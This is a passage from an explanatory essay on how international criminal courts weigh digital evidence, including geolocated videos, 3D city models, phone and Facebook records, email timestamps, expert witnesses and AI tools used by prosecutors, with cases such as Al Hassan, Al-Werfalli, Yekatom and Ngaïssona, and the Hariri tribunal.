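Cloud can lengthen that interval, and the images also lack detail. Even the sharpest commercial satellite images have pixels about 30 centimetres wide, so a car is some 15 pixels long and a standing man is little more than a dot. Such an image can show that a clinic burned but not who burned it, and a roof that soldiers set alight may look like one that caught fire by accident. Satellite images are therefore strong evidence of place, useful evidence of time and nearly worthless for identifying anyone.

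### The uploader and the people in the frame

The analyst also checks how long the Telegram channel has existed, whether it has posted from this town before, which side it favours and whether it has passed off old footage as new. A good history makes deception less likely, but the channel's owner may have received the clip from someone else.

It is easier to identify the group that the men in a video belong to than to identify each man. Badges, vehicle markings and accents may point to a particular brigade. To identify one man, the analyst also needs a clear face, a distinctive voice or a name that someone shouts, and preferably a witness who knows him. She should compare the man in the video with the suspect and with similar-looking people who were in the area, because an analyst who examines only the suspect will tend to find a resemblance.

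Even when a person in a video is reliably identified, the video may prove less than the prosecutor needs. A man standing near a burning clinic could be a bystander. The Leiden Guidelines say that judges may draw inferences from a video's content to the extent that it allows a definite finding. In the Krstić trial, the general denied knowing that a certain sabotage unit had come into his area. A video showed him walking past soldiers in that unit's uniform, and the judges concluded that he did know. The footage was decisive because the dispute was about his knowledge and the video placed him within sight of the soldiers.

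### A rehearsal in court

In 2022 the Global Legal Action Network (a group of lawyers), the investigative group Bellingcat and Swansea University tested these methods in a mock hearing under the law of England and Wales. McDermott and colleagues report that the exhibit was a Twitter video of an airstrike in Yemen, and that an investigator explained how they had established the place and time and searched online for corroboration.

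Nobody knew who had filmed the video, its metadata were missing, and someone had spliced two clips together. The defence relied on these defects, and also argued that the platform's algorithms had influenced what the investigator found and that an open-source analyst was no expert. The judge accepted the investigator as an expert, though international courts have their own practice on this question. He held that other evidence could make up for the video's defects, including a statement from a doctor who had treated patients after the attack, other online material, and an upload time that left little opportunity for sophisticated editing.

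The ruling is not binding and concerned only whether jurors could see the video. It still gives a realistic picture of how verification works, because no single technique was enough. The doctor's statement was probably the most valuable item, since it did not come from the internet.

### Al Mahdi: footage that nobody contested

The ICC first made major use of these methods in the case of Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi, who helped to destroy nine mausoleums and the door of a mosque in Timbuktu, Mali, in June and July 2012. The armed groups Ansar Dine and Al-Qaida in the Islamic Maghreb controlled the city at the time. The prosecution had videos of the destruction, some showing Al Mahdi, and satellite images of the sites. SITU Research, a New York visual investigations firm, placed the material on a satellite image of the city, where a viewer could click an icon to open each item.

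Al Mahdi pleaded guilty, and the judges convicted him in September 2016 after a three-day hearing. Article 65 of the Rome Statute required them to be satisfied that the facts supported his admission, so the footage still mattered. But he had accepted the prosecution's material, so his lawyers had no reason to ask whether a video showed the right mausoleum or the right man. ICC judges were comfortable with such evidence when both sides agreed about it, but the case is weak authority for what they would do in a dispute.

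White observes that the ICC has mainly used geolocation and expert reports to look for signs of authenticity within the material itself. She notes that judges, who are not specialists in digital evidence, rely heavily on experts and corroboration and have had little need to explain their reasoning. A guilty plea reduces that need further.

### Al-Werfalli: enough for a warrant

On 15 August 2017 the ICC issued a warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a commander in the Al-Saiqa Brigade, a Libyan special forces unit. He was suspected of committing or ordering 33 murders in and around Benghazi between June 2016 and July 2017. A comment in ICC Forum's *The Cyber Evidence Question* calls this the first ICC warrant to rely significantly on evidence posted on social media. Seven videos, one for each incident in the warrant, appeared to show Al-Werfalli shooting prisoners or ordering others to shoot them.

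The videos were unusually strong evidence of who was responsible, because the suspect appeared in them and his own side had published some of them. The judges also had witness interviews, internal orders and posts by the brigade's media centre, so they did not depend entirely on the videos.

Bellingcat separately tried to establish where and when one of the killings happened. Its analysts matched the video's background to a half-built housing development near Benghazi, and a satellite image from July 2017 showed dark stains, probably blood, on the ground at the same spot. If they were right, the image supports both the location and the claim that the killing was real, since a staged execution would not normally leave stains visible from orbit. No trial court tested this work.

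No trial court tested the videos either. Gunmen reportedly killed Al-Werfalli in Benghazi in March 2021, and the ICC ended the case the following year. A warrant only has to meet the lowest of the ICC's three standards of proof, and judges issue it without hearing from the defence. As ICC Forum points out, the warrant left open how the prosecutor would have used the videos at trial and whether the judges would have admitted them. The warrant is good evidence that online footage can start a case, but not that it can prove guilt at trial.

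### Al Hassan: a contested trial

Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz Ag Mohamed Ag Mahmoud was the de facto chief of the Islamic police in Timbuktu during the same occupation. Unlike Al Mahdi, he contested the charges. According to the ICC's *Questions and answers* (2024), 52 prosecution witnesses and 22 defence witnesses appeared in court, and the record held 13,275 items of evidence. On 26 June 2024 the judges convicted him, by majority, of some of the charges. He was sentenced to ten years in November 2024, and a panel of appeal judges reduced the sentence in July 2025.

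SITU Research's *ICC Digital Platform and the Al Hassan Case* (2024) explains how the prosecution presented its videos. ICC forensic staff had used lasers to measure the exact shape of walls and streets in parts of Timbuktu, and SITU turned the scans into a 3D model of the city. When a prosecutor opened a video, the view of the model moved to the position from which it was filmed, so that the walls in the footage lined up with those in the model. In one example, the prosecution placed old footage inside a detailed model of the former bank that served as the Islamic Police headquarters, and everyone in the courtroom could see how well the two matched.

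This is geolocation in three dimensions, and it is very convincing for well-scanned buildings but weaker elsewhere. The team could not scan some areas because of the security situation and a lack of time, so SITU modelled them from photographs, ground videos and drone footage, at a much lower resolution. If a disputed video had been used to model a street, its match with that part of the model would not be evidence that it was filmed there.

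The fit also does not date the footage, since the bank would have looked much the same a year earlier. The uniforms narrow the date, because the groups held Timbuktu only from April 2012 to January 2013. A genuine video of Islamic Police at work there must come from those ten months.

The Intercept's *How 3D Models and Other Technology Could Make it Easier to Convict* (2023) describes how, during the prosecution's opening against Al Hassan in 2020, the prosecutor moved through a 3D model of the city to an open area and played a video. In it, a man with a whip brought out two handcuffed men, made them kneel and flogged them in front of a crowd that included children. The charges, which the ICC (2024) annexed to its judgment, include the public whipping of two young men around 8 July 2012 and describe Al Hassan delivering lashes. According to the prosecution, he was the man with the whip. JusticeInfo's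 *Sentencing Al Hassan, and his judges* reports that the prosecution returned to the man with the whip at the sentencing hearing in September 2024, and that the two sides still disagreed about some of the footage.

#### Did the judges rely on the model?

Sources disagree about whether the defence objected to the model. The Intercept quotes an email in which Al Hassan's lawyers complained of "unfair prejudice" because the material was inherently persuasive, and reports that the court overruled them. SITU says the defence did not challenge the platform's use, as long as the court admitted everything in it separately, and asked for access and training. The lawyers may well have objected at first and then settled for safeguards. The email is better evidence of whether they objected at all, because SITU built the platform for the prosecution.

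The lawyers worried that people trust what they can see. McDermott and colleagues share this worry, and criticise the ICC's remark in the Lubanga case that a video can largely "speak for itself". They also report early findings from a mock-jury study in which seven groups examined open-source evidence rigorously. But those jurors were lay people who had heard an expert explain a video's weaknesses, so the result is only modestly reassuring about how professional judges would assess a polished 3D model of a city.

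The judges certainly viewed the model and allowed its use throughout the trial, but there is no good evidence that they relied on it for any finding. In a press release the day after the verdict, *Digital Evidence Platform developed by SITU used at International Criminal Court trial* (2024), SITU Research called the platform "a small detail" in the substance of the trial and celebrated the judges' acceptance of it as a precedent. SITU would presumably have mentioned any finding based on its model. The condition that SITU describes also makes the model a way of viewing the evidence, which consists of the videos and scans.

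#### What the judgment adds on videos

The most useful remarks on this kind of material in the public version of the judgment (ICC, 2024) are in footnotes. Opinio Juris cites a note to paragraph 726 as an example of the importance judges attach to testimony from a document's author, and a note to paragraph 1031 on the need to corroborate videos. Corroboration is not a legal requirement, so these notes describe how judges weigh such evidence in practice. A prosecutor with the clinic video should therefore look for the person who filmed it or someone else who was there, even if the geolocation is good.

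The verdict also shows that proving where and when a crime happened does not necessarily prove that the accused was responsible for it. The judges found that rape and sexual slavery had taken place in Timbuktu under the occupation, but they did not hold Al Hassan responsible and acquitted him of all charges of gender-based violence. They also acquitted him of attacking religious and historic buildings. The judges could view a house or a mausoleum in the model, but the prosecution needed other evidence of his role, knowledge and contribution to prove that he was responsible for what other men did there.

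## When do judges trust phone records, messages and emails?

Prosecutors depend heavily on records from phone companies and online platforms to prove who gave orders, because a commander who never appears on camera may still have phoned the men who burned a clinic or messaged them on Facebook. These records raise fewer doubts about forgery than a video from an anonymous Telegram channel. They are weaker evidence of identity, because a phone company's records show which number was called but not who answered.

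The ICC examined these records most fully in its judgment of 24 July 2025 against Yekatom and Ngaïssona. Heinze considers the judgment's handling of electronic evidence unprecedented at the Court in scope and depth. In the earlier case against Bemba and four others, over offences such as corrupting witnesses, the case record included four Facebook photographs, but the judges did not discuss them when ruling on documents or in the judgment.

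By contrast, the Yekatom and Ngaïssona record included about 104 items related to call data records and about 943 Facebook items. The Facebook items included private messages and screenshots of posts, according to Opinio Juris. The prosecution used them to support its claims about where Ngaïssona had been and how he had coordinated the Anti-Balaka. The phone items included call data, cell site information, and call sequence tables, which are spreadsheets that set out selected calls in a readable form. They helped show that particular people had been in contact, and when. Before the trial, the prosecution had also used call location data to show where Yekatom was at relevant times, as his lawyers noted in their *Defense motion to exclude* (2020).

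### Why the judges accepted the files as genuine

Nobody from Facebook testified, but the judges accepted the Facebook material and the call data as genuine because of how they had been obtained. Irish authorities got the Facebook material from the company, which has its European headquarters in Dublin, and authorities in the Central African Republic got the call data from four phone companies. The judges dismissed the defence's unsupported claims of tampering on the same basis.

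Heinze describes this as a presumption that material is authentic if it comes directly from Facebook through proper channels. Opinio Juris describes it more modestly, as a finding that nothing cast doubt on these particular files. The difference could matter in a later case, because the defence would have to rebut a presumption, whereas a finding about one set of files would leave the next chamber to examine for itself how the material reached the court.

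The route is good evidence because a forger could change the data only inside the company, in a government office or at the prosecutor's office, and the company could still compare its own copy with the one in court. But the safeguard depends on who handles the files. Irish officials had no obvious stake in a conflict in central Africa, while officials in Bangui were closer to it, and both accused had been prominent in the country's politics. This doesn't show that anyone altered the call data, but a defence team that could show an official had the motive and opportunity to do so would have a much better argument than the one the judges dismissed.

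Opinio Juris notes that the judges in the Bemba case also treated corporate watermarks on call data records as signs of authenticity. Anyone with ordinary software can copy a logo onto a false page, so a mark is weak evidence unless the court also knows how the page reached it. The Leiden Guidelines' *Call Data Records* chapter describes a stronger check from the same case, in which call data confirmed intercepted conversations, so a forger would have had to make two separate sets of records agree.

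The Yekatom and Ngaïssona judges were not lenient about documents in general. They refused to rely on four supposed child soldiers, partly because the documents on their ages included forged or overwritten birth certificates.

### The presumption for call data records

A genuine phone record can still be wrong, but the judges held that call data records and cell-site items can "generally be presumed reliable". They reasoned that automated systems generate, transfer and check the records in the ordinary course of business, and that people with enough knowledge oversee the collection. They also said that network operators have their own interest in accurate records, and that nobody can alter the records in their raw form.

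The strongest argument for trusting phone records is that companies make them in the ordinary course of business. A phone company logs a call within moments so that it can bill the customer, long before anyone knows that the call will matter to a court. The company has no reason to lie, and customers would soon complain if its system regularly logged the wrong numbers. Common-law courts have long relaxed their rules of evidence for business records for similar reasons.

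The argument is less persuasive for cell sites. A bill usually depends on the phone numbers and the length of the call, so customers notice errors in those. Few would notice if the company had logged the wrong mast.

The claim about alteration also goes too far, because a raw record is a file that someone with the right access can edit. It would be safer to say that changes are hard to hide, since a call between two networks normally leaves an entry at each.

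The defence can rebut the presumption by showing "specific examples of irregularities" in how someone collected, stored, formatted or transmitted the records. Ngaïssona's lawyers had prepared to make such an argument. In an ICC transcript, his counsel tells a defence expert, Mr Brown, that he will ask about cell-site analysis and the forensic standards for call-record formats. The judges answered that some records were not more genuine than others because their formats differed, or because a company might have produced some for billing and others for tax or litigation. They treated how a record was created as a question of reliability, separate from authenticity.

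That distinction is sensible, but the presumption should not fully cover records prepared for litigation. A company that compiles a table because a prosecutor asked for it did not make the table in the ordinary course of business, even if it logged every call in the table that way. The presumption should cover the logged calls, but someone should still have to explain how the company selected them.

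It is also unclear how much evidence a single error would discredit. Suppose the defence found a specific irregularity, such as two entries that put the same phone in towns 200 kilometres apart at the same minute. The judges might disregard only those two entries, or they might stop presuming that anything from that company was reliable. The second response would make sense if the error came from a clock or conversion program that had affected every entry.

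### What the records could not prove alone

Despite the presumption, the judges gave call data records low probative value on their own. Even accurate data about a phone reveal little about a person. The judges identified four things that the phone or Facebook records could not establish without other evidence. The last column of the table below gives ordinary reasons why.

| Fact in dispute | What the record supplies | Why it is not enough |
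|---|---|---|
| Who wrote a Facebook message | The account, the time, an IP address | Someone else may have used the account |
| Where the writer was | An IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection | Many customers may share one address, and traffic may pass through another city or country |
| Who held a phone | A phone number and a handset | People lend phones and register them in other names |
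| Whether two particular people spoke | Two numbers, a time and a duration | Somebody else may have called or answered |

The judges said in paragraph 154 that a Facebook message has little probative value without a statement or testimony from someone who took part in the exchange, wrote the post or otherwise knows about its contents. Judges at the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals had also stressed the value of hearing from a document's author. As with videos, hearing from such a person affects how much weight the evidence gets but is not legally required.

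In the clinic case, the company's records might show a four-minute call from a number linked to the commander to a fighter's number at 13:40, shortly before the fire. The prosecutor would then want a witness who regularly reached the commander on that number, or a phone that had it saved under his name. She would need one of the two men to reveal what they said, or an intercept of the call, to prove its content. Otherwise the call is evidence only of contact at a suspicious time.

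### From a phone to its user: the Hariri case

The Special Tribunal for Lebanon had to identify phone users on a much larger scale. On 14 February 2005 a bomb in Beirut killed Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister of Lebanon, and 21 other people, and injured at least 226. The UN Security Council created the tribunal in 2007, and it tried the suspects in their absence because the Lebanese authorities never managed to arrest them. According to the tribunal's *Appeal Judgment* (2022), the prosecution's case was essentially circumstantial, and most of its evidence came from telecommunications. Before the verdict, Just Security's *Special Tribunal for Lebanon Is Set to Issue Historic Ruling* reflected the difficulty of linking a phone to its user when it described data that connected the defendants, "or at least their phones", to key places in the city.

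#### Turning billions of entries into evidence

The tribunal's trial judges explained in a ruling on call sequence tables that the data covered every mobile call and text message in Lebanon between 2003 and 2010. The records showed how long each call lasted but none of its content. The Leiden Guidelines report that the judges declined to admit the raw records, which were billions of entries in long strings of numbers and symbols. The parties instead extracted the calls of particular phones into tables.

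Extracting phone records into a table can introduce errors or leave out inconvenient calls, so the other side must be able to check the table against the records. In the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Prosecutor v Ayyash et al* (2018), the prosecution objected to a defence table, and the defence relied on an internal memorandum explaining how it had made the table. The defence argued that anyone could use the memorandum to compare the table with the records, and that the prosecution had found no contradictions.

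#### Phones that move together

People planning a killing can buy phones under false names and use them only to call one another, so the subscriber's name may not identify the user. Analysts look instead for co-location. The Daily Star's *STL* (2017), a newspaper report on the cross-examination of the expert John Edward Philips, describes this as calls made within a short time, from the same area of network coverage, by several phones attributed to one person.

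Investigators start with a phone whose user they already know, perhaps because he calls his wife and his dentist on it, and compare its movements with those of the covert phone. If both phones connect through neighbouring masts in south Beirut at 9:00, in the city centre at 11:15 and in a northern suburb at 18:40, and do the same on other days, one person may be carrying both.

Some invented numbers show why repetition matters. Suppose the country has *N* = 2 million phones, and at any given moment an unrelated phone has a *p* = 5% chance of being near the known one. If *k* separate occasions are independent, the expected number of unrelated phones that match on all of them is:

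*N* × *p*^*k*

With three occasions, about 250 phones would match by coincidence. With five, the expected number would be below one, and with ten, the chance of even one would be about two in ten million.

Assuming that matches are independent makes this method look stronger than it is. Ten matches during one evening in the same restaurant provide roughly as much evidence as one. Drivers and bodyguards also travel with the suspect. If a bodyguard is nearby 90% of the time, his phone has about a 35% chance of matching on all ten occasions. The method therefore separates a suspect from strangers much better than from his companions.

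Analysts should therefore look just as hard for times when the phones were apart. If both were active at 14:00 on opposite sides of the country, one person was not carrying both. A long record with no such conflict, including trips that the person's companions did not take, is much stronger evidence that one person carried both phones than a high count of matches.

#### One set of records, two results

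On 18 August 2020 the trial judges attributed covert phones to Salim Ayyash and convicted him on every charge. They acquitted three other men, Hassan Merhi, Hussein Oneissi and Assad Sabra. The prosecution had accused them of helping to spread a false claim of responsibility, in which a man on a video said a fictitious group had carried out the attack. The prosecution appealed against the acquittals of Merhi and Oneissi.

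Merhi's case depended largely on a covert phone that the parties called Green 071. The trial judges were not satisfied that he had used it. The appeal judges found that the trial judges had miscalculated how often the phone connected through a particular cell, and that, on all the evidence, no reasonable court could have failed to attribute the phone to Merhi. Their analysis covered co-location, the areas where the phone was usually active and the people Merhi contacted. They rejected the prosecution's complaint that the trial judges had made a legal error by setting a minimum number of calls for attribution.

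Much of the argument in Oneissi's case concerned where phones had been on the afternoon of the bombing. A phone company's coverage map predicts which cell should serve each spot best. The trial judges used an estimate that such maps were 60 to 70% accurate, but the appeal judges held that they had misunderstood it and defined the possible locations too broadly. Such a figure is easy to misread because when a map shows the wrong cell, the right one is often adjacent, so the phone may be only a few streets from where the map puts it.

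The trial judges also thought that congestion on one network after the explosion had undermined the location evidence. When a cell is full, the network can pass a call to a neighbouring cell, a process called directed retry, and the record then shows the wrong area. The appeal judges found that the trial judges had erred on this point as well.

On 10 March 2022 the five judges convicted both men. They held that the movements and activity of three phones, known as the Purple phones, and the fact that the users discarded them at the same time after the attack, proved that Merhi had coordinated the false claim. One judge dissented in part but agreed with the result.

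The reversal is striking because appeal judges normally defer to trial judges on facts, and the two benches had the same phone data. They disagreed about cell coverage and how to combine many small pieces of evidence, not about whether the companies had logged the calls correctly. A presumption that business records are reliable does not settle either question.

The case is a precedent for drawing such inferences but a poor test of them. Defence lawyers presumably worked without instructions, according to Just Security, so no defendant could say, for example, that he had lent his phone to a cousin. Ayyash's conviction never received a full appeal, because the appeal judges held that lawyers assigned to an absent defendant had no standing to bring one. All three convicted men were still at large when UN News' *Justice served* (2023) reported the tribunal's closure, and the tribunal's rules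 entitled them to a new trial in person if they appeared.

### Should judges assume that messages are false?

Phone records are entirely machine-made. With a Facebook message, the platform logs which account sent it and when, but a person chose the words, and people repeat rumours and lie, especially in a war. The defence in the Yekatom and Ngaïssona case cited that danger when it asked the judges to presume that "all messages are misinformation unless proven otherwise".

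The judges refused and said they would assess the material case by case. Opinio Juris welcomes this as a stand against the liar's dividend, the advantage a guilty person gains when so much false material is circulating that people stop believing genuine evidence.

Refusing to presume that messages are false also fits the rules better. A general presumption of falsehood would require the prosecution to support every message with another source before it could count, which comes close to the legal requirement of corroboration that Rule 63(4) forbids. The presumption would also make little sense for some messages, such as the order "Bring your men to the bridge at six", which cannot be true or false. The order matters because someone sent it, and the fighters' arrival at six would show that they had received it or something like it.

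The defence's loss mattered less in practice than it seems, because the judges gave unexplained messages little probative value. A prosecutor who relied on a bare claim in a chat, such as a boast about an attack, would still need a witness or other evidence to support it.

### Emails with the wrong times

According to Heinze, the defence pointed to inconsistent formatting and incorrect time stamps in Ngaïssona's Yahoo emails, alleged breaches in the chain of custody, and said that some items might have changed before disclosure. It argued that these errors undermined the whole collection. Witnesses had authenticated only some of the emails in court.

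The judges examined the emails together with the testimony and disagreed. They held that the errors did not show "a pattern which affects the overall reliability of the collection". They accepted the emails and weighed them alongside the other evidence, especially testimony from people who could explain the exchanges.

Time stamps often go wrong for ordinary technical reasons. An email's header normally records the sender's local time and its offset from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference clock. Software that exports thousands of emails may drop the offset or convert only some of the times. Bangui is one hour ahead of UTC, so an email sent there at 00:30 on 5 December 2013 could appear in an export as 23:30 on 4 December. An email with this kind of error can still be entirely genuine.

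A one-hour error in an email's timestamp could still matter. It might decide whether the email shows that Ngaïssona knew about an attack before it began, such as the Anti-Balaka attack on the town of Bossangoa on 5 December 2013. It would make no difference if the prosecutor offered the email only to show that he knew the man he was writing to. The judges' finding answers the defence's challenge to the collection as a whole, so a defence team would do better to challenge the few emails whose exact time matters and ask for their original headers.

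The finding is also a little hard to reconcile with the rule for call data records, which the defence can rebut with specific examples of irregularities. The defence did identify specific irregularities in the emails, but the judges looked for a pattern. The two kinds of record differ, and the judges had witnesses who could explain some of the emails. Even so, defence lawyers may reasonably wonder how many errors would be enough, and Heinze has a similar worry about the judges' holistic method in general.

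### The pending appeals

An appeal could still change these findings, as there appears to have been no appeal judgment by early December 2026. The ICC's *Decision on the “Defence Application under Regulation 37(2)”* (2026), from an unrelated case about Darfur, cites a ruling of 5 November 2025 on the length of Yekatom's appeal brief, with a case number that indicates three appeals. Another ICC filing cites two rulings on extending the time limits. All of these rulings are procedural.

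For now, the presumption for call data records rests on the authority of a single trial chamber. Under Article 21 of the Rome Statute, other ICC judges may apply principles from the Court's earlier decisions but need not, so a chamber with doubts about a particular phone company could set the presumption aside and assess its records freely under Rule 63.

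## Who may explain digital evidence to the judges?

The judges in the Hariri case heard an expert on how phones connect to network cells. Judges may likewise need someone to tell them whether a wall in a video is a particular wall in Timbuktu, and how certain the match is. At the ICC, that person usually appears as an expert witness, who has more freedom than other witnesses to give opinions.

### Experts and witnesses of fact

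A witness of fact may tell the judges only what she personally saw, heard or experienced, while an expert may give an opinion about events she never witnessed. In the clinic case, the analyst could testify as a witness of fact that she found the video on Telegram on a certain day and computed its hash. If she also says that its landmarks match a street in the town, she is giving an opinion, and the defence can ask what qualifies her to give it.

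*Expert Evidence and Digital Open Source Information* (Gillett and Fan, 2023) collects the Court's rulings on expert witnesses. In the Ntaganda case, the judges described an expert as someone whose specialised knowledge, skill or training can help them with a disputed technical issue. They expected experts to be neutral. An expert's report must also stay within the expert's field.

One party usually picks the expert and sends a letter of instruction. The expert describes her method and findings in a report, which the party discloses to the other side well before she testifies. Judges can also order a report themselves, have both parties instruct one expert, or question rival experts together. The judges in the Lubanga case tried joint instruction so that no single party's viewpoint would influence the expert, even unconsciously, but in many later cases the parties still chose their own experts.

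Experts are not supposed to say whether the accused is guilty or whether the prosecution has proved an element of the crime. The Rwanda tribunal excluded Bernard Lugan's opinions on the planning of genocide and the conduct of the accused for this reason. Yet in its case about the radio station RTLM, it accepted expert evidence that the broadcasts had encouraged killings, which was close to the question the judges had to answer. An expert on the clinic video can safely say that it was filmed outside the clinic, but whether the brigade attacked a hospital is for the judges to decide.

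A voice expert in the Al Hassan trial stayed within this limit. He compared clips that supposedly contained the accused's voice with recordings of Al Hassan speaking in court. His software produced likelihood ratios, which he reported in phrases such as "strongly supports" and "slightly supports". A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the similarity would be if the accused were speaking than if someone else were. The probability that he was speaking also depends on the other evidence:

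odds after the comparison = likelihood ratio × odds before it

Suppose the likelihood ratio is 1,000. If 10,000 other men could equally well have made the recording, the odds that the accused is the speaker rise from 1:10,000 to 1:10, a probability of about 9%. If witnesses have narrowed the possible speakers to the accused and ten others, the same ratio gives odds of 100:1, or about 99%. The expert can supply the ratio, but the judges have to decide how many men might have been speaking.

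### Who qualifies in a field without a profession?

Open-source investigators have no qualification as officially recognised as a pathologist's medical licence, and the ICC's application form for experts lists ballistics, finance and psychology but not open-source investigation. Eliot Higgins, who founded Bellingcat, has said that anyone can learn to do the work. This is a problem for a party that calls an open-source investigator as an expert, because if anyone can learn the work, the judges may not need an expert.

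Judges sometimes need specialists to explain digital evidence. In the Dutch trial over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over Ukraine on 17 July 2014, Russia pointed out that the metadata of a key video gave the date as 16 July. This looked like proof of fabrication, but specialists knew that a glitch in Google's conversion software had stamped videos uploaded to YouTube on 17 July with the previous day's date. A judge searching online would probably not have found this out.

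Earlier tribunals were inconsistent about credentials. The Rwanda tribunal refused to accept a member of Rwanda's constitutional court as an expert on Rwandan constitutional law. In another case it accepted a witness as an expert on the press partly because he knew 43 of the 51 publications listed to him. Gillett and Fan propose six factors to make such decisions more predictable.

| Factor | What the clinic analyst might offer |
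|---|---|
| Experience and competence | A record of past investigations, ideally for reputable institutions |
| Earlier recognition as an expert | A ruling from another court, along with any criticism of her evidence |
| Qualifications | A degree or a course in open-source investigation |
| Knowledge beyond the judges' own | More than the ability to run a reverse image search |
| Commitment to ethical duties | Training in neutrality, consent and avoiding harm |
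| Peer review | A colleague who checks her location before she signs the report |

Judges would consider the factors together, generally giving experience the most weight. The list has no legal force, but a chamber could already use it without changing any rule. Its weakest item is earlier recognition, because one lenient ruling can help an expert qualify in every later trial, while a capable newcomer has no such ruling to cite. The requirement of knowledge beyond the judges' own will also become harder to meet as judges learn the basic techniques, which Gillett and Fan want them to do.

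### Can the person who found the video be neutral?

The analyst who found the clinic video knows the search better than anyone, but she also has a stake in the video being important. An outside expert is more detached but cannot answer for the original team's mistakes. Gillett and Fan warn that the other side will have strong grounds to object to an expert who joined only after the team had finished its work.

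Working for one party does not automatically disqualify an expert. Prosecution analysts testified at the Yugoslavia tribunal, although in the Milutinović case the judges rejected Philip Coo's military report because he belonged to the prosecution's staff. Gillett and Fan say the expert should carry out or supervise the analysis, name everyone who helped and describe what each person did. Courts should also be willing to hear several members of a team, since an expert in satellite images may know little about Telegram.

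For the clinic video, the safest arrangement would be for the analyst to testify as a witness of fact about her search and capture, and for someone who had not seen the caption to work out the location and testify as the expert. Many small groups don't have enough people for this, so judges should probably give the opinion more weight when the work is divided this way, but still hear it when it isn't.

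### The video expert in Al Hassan

The prosecution called AmyLynn Hak to identify the places in videos and photographs from Timbuktu. According to the transcript for 14 April 2021 (ICC, *Trial Hearing*), the judges had recognised her as an expert in August 2020. She held a certificate in forensic video analysis from an American professional association. She wrote her report while working for the prosecution as a forensic officer, a post she held from 2018 to 2020.

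Hak compared "questioned" images, whose location was in dispute, with "known" images that prosecution staff had supplied, such as drone footage. She looked first for features that many buildings share, such as brickwork and a light-coloured front, then for marks and damage that might be unique to one wall. She recorded hash values for her files and the number of each video frame so that another analyst could find the same picture.

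Melinda Taylor, for the defence, first asked Hak about the known images. Hak agreed that the prosecution had told her she need not examine them technically, that she had accepted the locations it gave, and that she would not know if one was wrong. This was probably the defence's best point, because Hak could show that two images matched, but the name of the place came from whoever had taken the known image, and that was the person to question about it.

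The following day, Taylor challenged Hak's reasoning (ICC, *Trial Hearing*, 2021). Hak accepted that if disputed image A was similar to disputed image B and also to known image C, she treated all three as similar. Taylor replied that a tree is like a frog because both are green, and like a flower because both are plants, but a frog is not like a flower. The objection is sound when the images share only common features such as brickwork, but it fails if A and B show the same crack in the same wall, and A and C do too, because then all three show the same wall.

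Hak also conceded that she might have missed an edit in one of the videos, though she thought such an edit irrelevant to finding the location. Taylor then said that a Canadian court had rejected her evidence in an earlier case because she lacked independence. Hak answered that the court had qualified her as an expert and that she had not heard that criticism. She said she had asked prosecutors in that case to describe the suspect before she began because so many people appeared in the footage.

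The judges' response was mostly procedural. When Taylor objected to leading questions, the presiding judge, Antoine Kesia-Mbe Mindua, sided with the prosecutor to save time. He also allowed Taylor to continue after the prosecutor complained that she was inviting speculation. Attacks on an expert's method usually affect how much weight the evidence gets, which judges tend to decide in the judgment. The conviction doesn't show how well these attacks worked, because the judges could also rely on thousands of other items and many witnesses.

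### Human and machine bias

In a 2021 article, *Open Source Information's Blind Spot*, Yvonne McDermott, Alexa Koenig and Daragh Murray distinguish two kinds of bias in open-source investigation. Human bias lies in an investigator's own thinking, while machine bias comes from the tools. Both can affect what investigators find and how they interpret it.

Hak gave an example of human bias. A reference photograph is usually sharper than the disputed footage. An analyst who studies the photograph first may then see its details, such as cracks in a wall, in the blurred video because her mind is trying to match the two. Hak therefore finished examining the disputed images before she looked at the reference images.

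This was a good precaution, but the prosecution had weakened it. Prosecution staff had sorted the disputed images into folders by site, and Hak agreed that she had relied on their grouping. They also sent her a link to the prosecution's 3D model before she wrote an addendum about a hotel, and the model already placed the disputed videos in the building. Hak told the court that she had closed the link and refused to use the model as a reference, and that she had analysed the videos before she saw it.

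No second analyst carried out a blind verification, in which an equally qualified colleague receives the same material mixed with control samples and does not know which match the first analyst chose. A colleague guessing at random among ten walls would pick the same one as the first analyst only one time in ten.

Machine bias is harder to detect. Gillett and Fan note that two people who type the same search terms may get different results, because algorithms decide what each sees. If the clinic analyst has spent months watching one side's channels, a platform may show her the soldiers setting the fire but not a post suggesting that the other side did it, and she would not notice the gap. A colleague can repeat her search from a different account and in another language, and compare the results.

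### What must the expert disclose?

In the Ongwen case, the prosecution asked for the material behind a defence psychiatric report, and ICC judges held that an expert's sources must be clear and easily accessible to the other side on request. For an open-source expert, those sources should include a log of her searches, because the other side may not be able to reproduce her searches. Gillett and Fan criticise the prosecution's instructions to Hak in Al Hassan, which said she could use other means besides the reference material, such as Google Earth, but not whether she should search for new images or save the results. Hak testified that she took the instructions to mean checking any GPS coordinates in the files.

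Software, including the AI in the ICC prosecutor's Project Harmony, makes disclosure more complicated. *The Use of AI at the ICC* (Opinio Juris, 2023) lists translation, transcription, pattern finding, facial identification, image enrichment and video analytics among the planned uses. A paper on the ICC Bar Association (ICCBA) website suggests that algorithms could help identify command structures, which in many cases is close to the question of guilt.

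Whether someone should have to explain the software in court depends on how the prosecutor uses its output. If software flags a message and an investigator then reads it, the message is the evidence, and the court can judge it like any other. If the prosecutor offers the software's conclusion, such as a match between two faces, the judges are receiving an opinion from a program that cannot be sworn in or questioned. Someone who understands the program should have to defend it in court.

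Article 67(2) of the Rome Statute requires the prosecutor to disclose evidence that may show innocence or damage the credibility of the prosecution's case, and Rule 77 covers material that would help the defence prepare. Neither mentions software, but a known error rate would arguably fall under both. The table below lists what the other side would need, but this is an inference, and the Court has not adopted the list.

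| Use | Likely error | What the other side would need |
|---|---|---|
| Translation or transcription | A wrong word, or a name the software misheard | The recording, the software's name and version, and any human corrections |
| Pattern finding | Relevant files that the software never flagged | The settings, the collection it searched, and a human check of some unflagged files |
| Facial identification | A stranger who resembles the suspect | The score, the cut-off, the other candidates and the error rate for similar images |
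| Image enrichment | Detail that the camera never recorded | The original file and every step of the processing |

Of these errors, a bad translation is the easiest to correct, because anyone who speaks the language can listen to the recording. A facial match needs the most disclosure. Suppose a program wrongly matches two different faces once in every 1,000 comparisons. If the prosecutor searches a collection of 50,000 faces, she should expect about 50 false matches. A defence team that saw only the best match would not know about the others.

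### Would a stricter test help?

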